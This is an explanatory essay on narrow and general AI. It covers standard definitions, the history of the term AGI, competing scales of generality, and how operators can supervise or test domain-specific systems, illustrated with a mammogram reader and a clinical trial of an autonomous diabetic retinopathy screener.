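# Narrow AI and general AI, and what domain-specific systems ask of their operators

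## What narrow AI, general AI and supervision mean

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence for defined tasks in one domain, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. General AI handles a broad range of tasks. The difference matters to engineers, regulators and operators. Operators are the people who use, monitor or answer for a system while it works. The operator of a narrow system deals with only one kind of output, but may not be able to judge it.

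Some programs only read mammograms. Such a program receives the X-ray images from a breast screening and returns a score for how likely they are to show cancer, often with marks on the suspicious regions. It cannot read a chest X-ray or take a patient's history. The operator is a radiologist, who looks at the same images, sees the score, and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests.

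Suppose the program finds small tumours more reliably than this radiologist, though trials would have to establish how often that is true in real screening. It returns a high score for an image that looks normal. The score may come from a real pattern too faint for a human reader, or from a quirk of the scanner that happened to coincide with cancer in the training images. The radiologist can't tell which by looking harder. Overruling every score that looks wrong would discard the cases the program was bought for, in which it is right and the radiologist is wrong. Accepting every score would mean that nobody is supervising. It is therefore unclear how someone can supervise an analysis they cannot match. This problem arises even with a system that does only one task, if it does that task better than the person responsible for it.

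### The standard definitions

Two bodies that write international technical standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish a joint vocabulary for the field. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) has these entries:

- Narrow AI is a type of AI system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem".
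- General AI is a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". A note adds that people often use the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, in a stronger sense: a system that can perform all the tasks a human can.
- An automated system is one that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention".
- An autonomous system is one that can change its own "intended domain of use or goal" with nobody outside it stepping in, steering or watching over the change.

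The ISO and IEC definitions of narrow and general AI are not quite opposites, because narrowness depends on what a system is for and generality on what it manages to do. A system that attempts everything and does all of it badly fits neither definition. The definitions also don't quantify "broad" or "satisfactory", so researchers have built separate scales of generality.

The ISO/IEC definition of autonomy is stricter than the everyday one. If the mammogram program sorts examinations all night with nobody in the building, it is automated but not autonomous, because it cannot change its domain (mammograms) or its goal (a cancer score). To be autonomous, it would have to, for example, start reading chest X-rays without being told to, or drop cancer detection in favour of keeping the recall rate down. Continuous learning, which ISO/IEC define as incremental training during operation, would not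 make it autonomous either, because such training can change how well the program scores mammograms while leaving its domain and goal the same.

Few other writers define autonomy this strictly. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey that finds no standard definition of "agent", treat autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. The overnight program is autonomous by that definition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the ISO/IEC definition but prefers another, the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction. The overnight program probably doesn't meet that definition, since scoring an image is hardly a long sequence of actions. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee advising the Air Force wrote that autonomous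 systems can respond to situations that nobody explicitly programmed or anticipated. Whether a new patient's mammogram counts as such a situation is debatable.

So a vendor who calls a product "autonomous" conveys little without specifying which meaning applies. For narrow systems, the ISO/IEC usage is clearer, where "automated" covers running unattended and "autonomous" is reserved for the much rarer system that changes its own job.

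### From minds to tasks

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the older terms weak and strong AI for two views of how computers relate to the mind, neither of which concerns how many tasks a system can perform. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating and testing hypotheses. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things.

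The philosopher John Searle accepted weak AI and attacked strong AI with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book, in English, for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to send back answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than this, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

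Critics replied that the room as a whole might understand even if the person in it does not. The dispute is about whether a system understands, and neither its skill nor its breadth settles that. Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. The program would now be called a narrow system, and a very modest one, but people who held that it understood the stories were making a claim of strong AI.

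The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used it to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious, so the definition sets aside Searle's question and depends on whether they can replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

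The phrase then went unused for some years, until others came up with it independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recounts that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI". Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong" with "narrow" AI, but Goertzel disliked "strong", partly because Searle had given it another meaning and partly because its natural opposite is "weak", and a narrow system can be strong at its task, as IBM's Deep Blue computer was at chess. Goertzel had doubts about "general" too, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

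Nearly all current definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 overview by a research organisation that tests AI models, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Some of the definitions METR collected measure AGI by profits or economic growth instead of cognitive ability.

Many introductions still say that all existing AI is narrow, which was true for decades but does not describe the leading systems of 2026. Earlier systems each had one task, and the best chess program in the world could not play draughts. An EBSCO reference article puts chatbots and smart assistants under "artificial narrow intelligence (weak AI)" with chess programs, which fitted the scripted chatbots of ten years ago. Now a single model writes software, proves theorems, translates, interprets images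 and answers questions about law and medicine. These leading systems are general AI in the basic ISO/IEC sense because they perform a broad range of tasks at a satisfactory level. The standards bodies have been catching up with this change, and in a draft amendment ISO/IEC (2025) proposed an entry for "foundation model", a model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks.

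The current disagreement is about the stronger sense. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, prominent computer scientists have argued that large language models already amount to AGI. Others reserve the term for a system that does everything a person can. People in either camp can drop the old sentence, because a system that can't do everything a person can may still be far from narrow.

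### Breadth, performance and independence

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines three properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do ("most economically valuable work"), performance is how well it does them ("outperform humans"), and independence of action is how much it does without a person directing or approving it ("highly autonomous"). People often confuse these properties, and assume that a narrow system must be weak or that only a general system acting alone is a concern.

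AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, shows that high performance doesn't require breadth. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits it with outperforming all human scientists at working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, but it is useless for anything else. It also has little independence, because it only returns a predicted structure and a biologist decides what to do next. A household thermostat has more independence but lower performance. It does one trivial task no better than a person with a thermometer and a switch, but runs for years without anyone approving what it does. A general chatbot that only produces text has great breadth but little independence, as long as a person has to act on each answer.

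Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise separate generality from autonomy, and they also distinguish autonomy from efficacy. They define autonomy as acting without external direction or control, and efficacy as how much a system can change in the world, which depends partly on where it operates. They contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that gives treatment directly through connected devices. Both could run the same software with the same accuracy, but only the first requires a person's judgement before anything affects the patient.

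Their scale of autonomy shows that the properties are hard to separate, even for people who set out to do so. Its six levels are adapted from those engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 1 a system can carry out a single automated task, at level 2 a range of tasks, and at level 3 the majority of them. At level 4 it can perform all tasks in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing the rest, and at level 5 all tasks with no oversight. The overnight mammogram program has a single task, which suggests level 1, but within its circumstances it does its whole job with nobody watching, which suggests level 4. The lower levels depend on how many tasks a system can do, so a narrow system can get a low score for autonomy simply because it is narrow.

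That result would mislead an operator. The hospital can take the same mammogram program, with the same breadth and error rate, and either show its scores to a radiologist or let it clear low-scoring examinations that no radiologist will open. The hospital decides how independent the program is through staffing and procedure, and needn't change the software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that a system gains autonomy only as people direct and oversee it less often or less closely.

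### Two senses of "supervision"

Human supervision means that a person watches or reviews a system's output and has the power to change it. Supervised learning is a training method in which the "supervision" comes from labels rather than from a person watching the system. A developer collects many past mammograms, gives each a label such as "cancer" or "no cancer", and adjusts the program until its scores agree with the labels. The draft ISO/IEC amendment uses the word in the same sense in its entry on self-supervised learning, which applies supervised learning algorithms to unlabelled data by generating the labels from the data itself.

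The two senses of "supervision" are independent. A hospital can use a program trained by supervised learning with no human supervision, and a radiologist can check the output for each image from a program that was developed without labels.

Labels matter to operators, though, because they help explain how a program can outperform the people who use it. If the label on a breast image records a radiologist's opinion, the program is trained to match that opinion, including any mistakes. If the label records the result of a biopsy, or a cancer found two years later, the program is trained to match what was in the breast, whether or not any radiologist saw it. Even these labels are imperfect, because a breast with a tumour that nobody ever found is labelled healthy. ISO/IEC caution that "ground truth", the usual term for the labelled value, does not imply a consistent match with the real world.

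### Terms for the operator's side

Human factors is the study of how people perform with equipment, procedures and organisations, and how to design these to suit people. The field is older than modern AI. The National Academies committee drew mainly on about forty years of research into how people work with automation, and judged that the difficulties carry over to AI. Three of these difficulties are named below.

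Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. The committee reports that correct recommendations can improve people's decisions, while incorrect ones make people more likely to make the same error. The radiologist's second look is therefore less independent of the system than the staffing plan suggests.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. People who oversee an automated system tend to have less of it than people who do the task by hand, so they are slower to notice when something has gone wrong and to understand the problem.

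Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the task.

The National Academies committee also wanted people involved because it judged in 2022 that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. That judgement has held up less well for general models than for narrow ones. A mammogram program may still misread images from a type of scanner that was missing from its training data, and somebody has to notice. The committee argues that to do so, people must stay highly skilled at the manual task, including knowing the cues that matter for a decision. A radiologist may have lost some of that skill after five years of confirming scores, or may never have had it if they trained alongside the program.

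## How generality is measured, and why the line is disputed

Researchers have built several scales of generality, which give conflicting results. Deep Blue, the chess computer, ranks below a trivial learning program on one scale and alongside the top 1% of skilled adults on another. By a third standard, nearly every chatbot is narrow. When a vendor calls a system general or specialised, an operator needs to know what the vendor measured.

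### A formula over all environments

The most ambitious scale is a single formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the definition into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The score Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) belongs to one agent. The other symbols mean the following:

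- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment, which receives each action and returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one every time. With biased coins a good agent would notice and change its guess.
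- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity, because hardly any program shorter than the string will produce it.
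- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

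Narrow systems score very low on this scale. Suppose that describing chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect play would then add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Deep Blue only plays chess, so it scores almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has paid off after each observation and picks the best one 90% of the time. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. This result makes sense for a measure of breadth, but the score wouldn't help a chess player choose an analysis tool.

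Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Being certain of K(μ) would require checking that no shorter program describes the same environment, but some shorter programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, cannot be computed for similar reasons. It would have to weigh every environment compatible with its history and choose the action with the best expected reward across them.

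The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way. This objection is serious because a weighting that favoured chess-like environments would put Deep Blue above the basic learner. K also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. However, even a 20-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

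François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objects that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise by adding training data, as Krakauer summarises it in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what was built into the system, how much experience it needed and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones. Suppose two mammogram programs are equally accurate, but one was trained on a million labelled images and the other on a thousand. If they started with similar built-in knowledge, Chollet would call the second more intelligent. A hospital might notice the difference only when it bought a new scanner and had to collect images for retraining.

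Legg and Hutter also give some credit for fast learning, because an agent collects reward from the first step and earns less while it is still exploring. But they don't deduct anything for knowledge the agent's developers built in.

### Levels of performance and degrees of breadth

A more practical approach is to compare systems with people. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) use a grid to rate performance and generality separately. Their categories of narrow and general are close to the ISO/IEC definitions, except that a general system must also be able to learn new skills, and physical tasks don't count. They measure performance in percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

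| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
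| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

In 2023, every system at the grid's top level, superhuman, was narrow. These systems included AlphaFold and Stockfish, a chess program that no human can match.

The ratings of language models are three years old and no longer describe the leading models. Morris and colleagues rated the models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. By November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) could cite AI-assisted, computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

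The overall rating of a 2026 model is harder to determine. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues did not specify the tasks or fix the proportion. They expected the proportion to be very high, though below 100%, and hesitated to commit even to a rule of 90%. They wanted a test that people would keep adding tasks to, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because a few ordinary tasks that people can do and it can't are enough.

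The rating can also depend on the user. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people could not write prompts that got its best results. A published rating may therefore reflect what a system does for people who are better at prompting than the operator.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two columns, narrow and general. They argue that breadth comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how narrow or general it is. Their scale runs from 0, for a system that can't do any task, to 5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at 1. A Waymo self-driving car is at 2, because driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at 3, because they work across several domains. A system at 4 would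 cover most human cognitive domains.

The new scale separates narrow systems better than the one from Morris and colleagues. Theirs would put AlphaGo and a fully self-driving car in the same column, although the car has to handle far more kinds of situation. The new scale distinguishes less well between systems higher up, where ChatGPT-3.5 ties with a later model that can also operate a computer. Any count of domains also depends on how one defines a domain. Driving is one domain if each job counts as a domain, but several if perception, prediction and route planning count separately.

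### Ten abilities and one average

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence derived from statistical analysis of test scores, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

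GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full ten points for reading and writing and for mathematics, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning about new problems and six for auditory processing. It got four each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, three for speed, and none for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new information from recent experience. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten areas. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, so the totals illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

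The test deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. Both AlphaFold and a program that read mammograms better than any radiologist would score close to zero.

A total of 57% could describe a system that is fairly good at everything or one that is superb at some things and hopeless at others. How much this matters depends on how one averages. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the corresponding root (the tenth root for ten scores), so one very low score pulls it down sharply. The harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, is stricter still. Here are three imaginary systems with scores from 0 to 1 on ten tasks:

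| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist: 1.0 on one task, 0.05 on nine | 0.145 | about 0.07 | about 0.055 |
| Uneven system: 1.0 on five tasks, 0.2 on five | 0.6 | about 0.45 | about 0.33 |
| Generalist: 0.6 on all ten | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The specialist's and the generalist's arithmetic means differ by a factor of about four, and their geometric means by a factor of nearly nine. But the uneven system has the same arithmetic mean as the generalist, even though an operator would certainly notice the difference between them.

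*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that the ten-ability score shouldn't let strength in one ability make up for failure in another, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. The proposed replacement averages over a range of means, from the arithmetic to the harmonic, and gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

These stricter numbers have a weakness too. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports 16% for GPT-5. Making that tiny number a thousand times larger would roughly double the result, even though the model hadn't changed. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30% would lift the geometric mean above 50% but add only three points to the arithmetic mean.

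The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean depends on whether anything can make up for the missing ability. A model that can't store new memories is badly limited if it works alone for weeks, so the arithmetic mean is too generous. If a person keeps the records and supplies them each time, the same gap may matter very little, and the geometric mean may be too harsh.

Krakauer instead studies generality through correlations between test scores. In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on the same five tests, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. This is partly because later models beat earlier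 ones at almost everything.

The pattern may be weakening. On a set of four tests, the factor's share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024, when models specialised in step-by-step reasoning arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence. If the drop holds up, operators will be less able to infer from a model's high score for general knowledge that it is also good at mathematics.

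### Whether people are general

All the comparisons with people assume that human intelligence is a sensible standard of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject this assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people seem general only because we define generality by the tasks that people can do. In their view, evolution equipped us to survive in the physical world, and we do other kinds of tasks poorly even after a lifetime of practice. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, who plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program.

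Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well across all computable environments. Hassabis claims the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough. They say we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because our lifespan and attention are finite, and we don't notice the rest because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

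The two sides are largely answering different questions. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can learn with the resources it has. The second question is more relevant to an operator. A radiologist who can't see the faint pattern behind a high score may have reached the limits of human vision, and being able to learn many other things won't help.

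Goldfeder and colleagues also conclude that AI developers should aim for specialists. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. However, the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, so one system can be better than another at most of them without contradicting the theorem.

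Their argument from limited resources is stronger. A system that has to fold laundry as well as predict protein structures will probably predict those structures less well than one built only for proteins, such as AlphaFold. They acknowledge, though, that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Kelly and colleagues also describe breakthrough-level performance by general models in mathematics, programming and science.

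Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns, much as Chollet would. They have not defined which tasks count as useful.

In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) also bases the distinction on adaptation but draws the line differently. Kriuk calls a system narrow if, whenever its surroundings require it to behave differently, a person has to make the change. By this definition, most large language models are narrow, however many subjects they cover, because people keep rewriting their prompts, retraining them and choosing what information to feed them. Narrowness is then a matter of degree, so a system that needs a hundred interventions per deployment is narrower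 than one that needs ten.

Kriuk turns this into an index, based on the number of settings that a person has to choose for each new task:

adaptivity = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings the system needs, h_max is the number a hand-tuned specialist system needs, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. A system that needs 10 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 90% as well, scores (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72.

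The index is crude, as Kriuk admits, and developers could game it by hiding their choices in constants fixed before deployment. It also counts one line of a prompt the same as a setting that takes weeks of experiments to find. And "narrow" is an odd word for models that cover so many subjects. But before buying either kind of system, a hospital should ask, as Kriuk does, who will have to do the work when conditions change.

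### Narrow by construction and narrow by restriction

Two products sold as breast-imaging assistants can work very differently. One might be a program that takes in X-ray images and can return only a score. The other might be a general model with instructions to discuss only breast images. The first is narrow by construction and the second by restriction. Both focus on a defined task, so both arguably fit the ISO/IEC definition of narrow AI. But the restricted model keeps all its other abilities. It processes its instructions as text, along with the user's text, and they make other behaviour less likely but not impossible.

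The EU's AI Act (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider places it on the market. This definition applies to the underlying model, so a general-purpose model remains one even if a hospital's assistant uses it only for mammograms.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for generality, but European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025 give an indicative one: more than 10^23 arithmetic operations in training, for a model that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training computation is only a rough measure of breadth. Under the guidelines, a model trained only to transcribe speech can exceed the threshold and still not count as general-purpose, because its range of tasks is narrow.

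How a system became narrow affects where an operator should expect it to fail. If it is narrow by construction, the form of its output is fixed and the likely causes of error are fairly few. Kriuk distinguishes four kinds of change that can cause errors in a narrow system, all of which could happen to the mammogram program. The hospital might buy a scanner that produces unfamiliar images. It might move the program from routine screening to a clinic for patients with symptoms, where cancer is much more common. Doctors might change their view of which findings need treatment, which would change the right answer for the same image. Or someone might deliberately alter images to cause errors.

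An operator can watch for each of these changes, and as long as none of them occurs, past error rates are a reasonable guide. The program may not warn the operator when one does. If somebody loads a chest X-ray by mistake and the developer has not added an input check, the program will still return a breast cancer score.

A general model restricted by its instructions is vulnerable to the same changes, and the restriction can also fail. A user might ask it about drug doses and get an answer, although nobody at the hospital tested it for that. Its breadth can also help, since it may recognise the chest X-ray and point out the mistake. Developers can wrap such a model in software that accepts only a number from 0 to 100 as output. This stops it from giving advice about drugs but doesn't make the number more accurate.

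Errors within the permitted domain are also harder to anticipate, because a general model can fail at things that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam to measure such failures. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four closely related ones. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

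The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related prompts, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five still got at least one answer right in every family of related prompts.

Randomly scattered errors would account for most of this fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97 to the fourth power). If the errors had all been in a few families that the model always failed, its consistent score would have stayed near 97%, and an operator could have learned to avoid those questions. Scattered errors are harder to plan for because a model may fail a question today that it answered correctly yesterday.

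Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, so they don't represent typical work, and the results can't be used to estimate how often a model would misread a mammogram. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. The restricted assistant would also be reading images, so a hospital testing one should give it the same image several times, with the question worded differently, before trusting a single correct answer.

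## With or without supervision: what standards and approvals require

A hospital can test whether a system does its task only if somebody has defined the task exactly. This matters most when nobody will check the individual results. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can blind people with diabetes. A primary care practice can act on its result without a doctor looking at the photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that this was the first such system the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. The paper calls the program autonomous, though in the ISO/IEC sense it is only automated.

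### What makes a task well specified

A task is well specified if its developer has fixed the inputs, the permitted outputs, a measure of success, an operating domain and a fallback. The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the system should work, and the fallback is what happens outside them. The eye screener has all five, and leaving out any of them would cause its own kind of trouble:

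- Inputs: the program takes four photographs, two of each eye, from set angles. Without this rule, a practice could submit four pictures of the left eye and get a clear result for a patient with a diseased right eye.
- Permitted outputs: the program can report more than mild disease, no such disease, or insufficient image quality. If it returned a free description of the retina instead, staff with no training in eye disease would have to interpret it.
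- Measure of success: sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears. A program that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity, so a developer who reported only that figure could sell a useless product.
- Operating domain: the FDA authorised the program for adults of 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent blurred vision. A practice that screened them anyway would have no measured error rate to go on.
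- Fallback: the program rejects poor photographs and staff take them again. Otherwise it would have to give a verdict on a blurred image, and that verdict would look like any other.

Many AI systems have no such specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes a general lack of specified behaviour in current AI applications. Even the screener's specification covers the task but not the method, and nobody wrote down which result each possible photograph should produce. The developers trained the program's detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images, then had to find out by trial how well the whole program worked.

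A trial also provides little evidence about a program that changes afterwards, so an outside company locked the screener before the trial began. Adelard points out that the developer of a system that keeps learning during use would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases.

### Testing a screener that no doctor checks

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye before and got four hours of training. They followed the same steps for each patient:

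1. A staff member takes the four photographs and submits them.
2. One algorithm checks their quality within seconds. If they fail, the staff member tries again, up to three attempts in all.
3. If the third attempt fails, the patient gets eye drops to widen the pupils, and the staff member has three more attempts.
4. Once the photographs pass, a second algorithm looks for signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and combines them into one result. If they never pass, the result is "insufficient quality".

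Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retinas to measure their thickness. Three specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures without seeing the program's results, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

The program flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The researchers had added high-risk patients to the sample, and in that sample the program missed 25 people, so about one in 23 of its clear results was wrong. It did better on the most urgent cases, flagging 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

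Abràmoff and colleagues write that the program beat targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But passing the formal tests only required ruling out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The program's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and three of the five authors had financial ties to the company. However, IDx had no access to the program or the results during the trial.

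An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to novices taking the photographs and partly to a stricter comparison. The experts in the laboratory had graded the same images that the program received, while those in the trial saw more than twice as much of the retina as the program's images showed.

The program never got usable photographs of 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. The same software misses more or fewer cases depending on what the medical practice does with these 33 people. If the practice sends them all to an eye specialist, the program and the referrals together catch 183 of the 208 people with the disease, or 88%. If it sends them home, the figure is 83%.

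A narrow system can also miss diseases it was not built to detect, and its error rate does not count those misses. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The program is not designed to detect glaucoma, and it cleared six of them. An eye specialist might have noticed the enlarged cups in the same photographs, but the system is designed to work without a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 people with full results may have had glaucoma and would have gone home without a referral.

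### Five working arrangements

The screener acts alone within limits, which is one of several ways to divide the work. A hospital could use the mammogram program in any of these five, which run from the most human involvement to the least:

| Arrangement | With the mammogram program | What the operator must notice | Time to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The radiologist asks for a score when in doubt | That a case needs a second opinion | As long as the reading takes |
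| Advice with every case | Every image comes with a score | That this particular score is wrong | As long as the reading takes |
| Sorting | The radiologist reads only high-scoring images | That the program is clearing cancers nobody sees | Months or years, until the cancers appear |
| Acting unless vetoed | The program sends recall letters at 5 p.m. unless someone stops them | That a letter is wrong, before it goes out | Until the deadline |
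| Acting alone within limits | The program sends the letters | That conditions have moved outside the limits | None in the single case |

Giving advice only on request protects the radiologist's own judgement, but it fails when they don't know they need help, such as when an image looks plainly normal to them. Giving advice with every case fixes this but exposes them to automation bias each time.

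When an AI system sorts images and sends only some to a radiologist, nobody supervises its decisions on the images it clears. This arrangement is easy to mistake for full supervision because the radiologist reads every image they receive. They can become very good at spotting false alarms but learn nothing about missed cancers, unless the hospital also has somebody read a sample of the cleared images.

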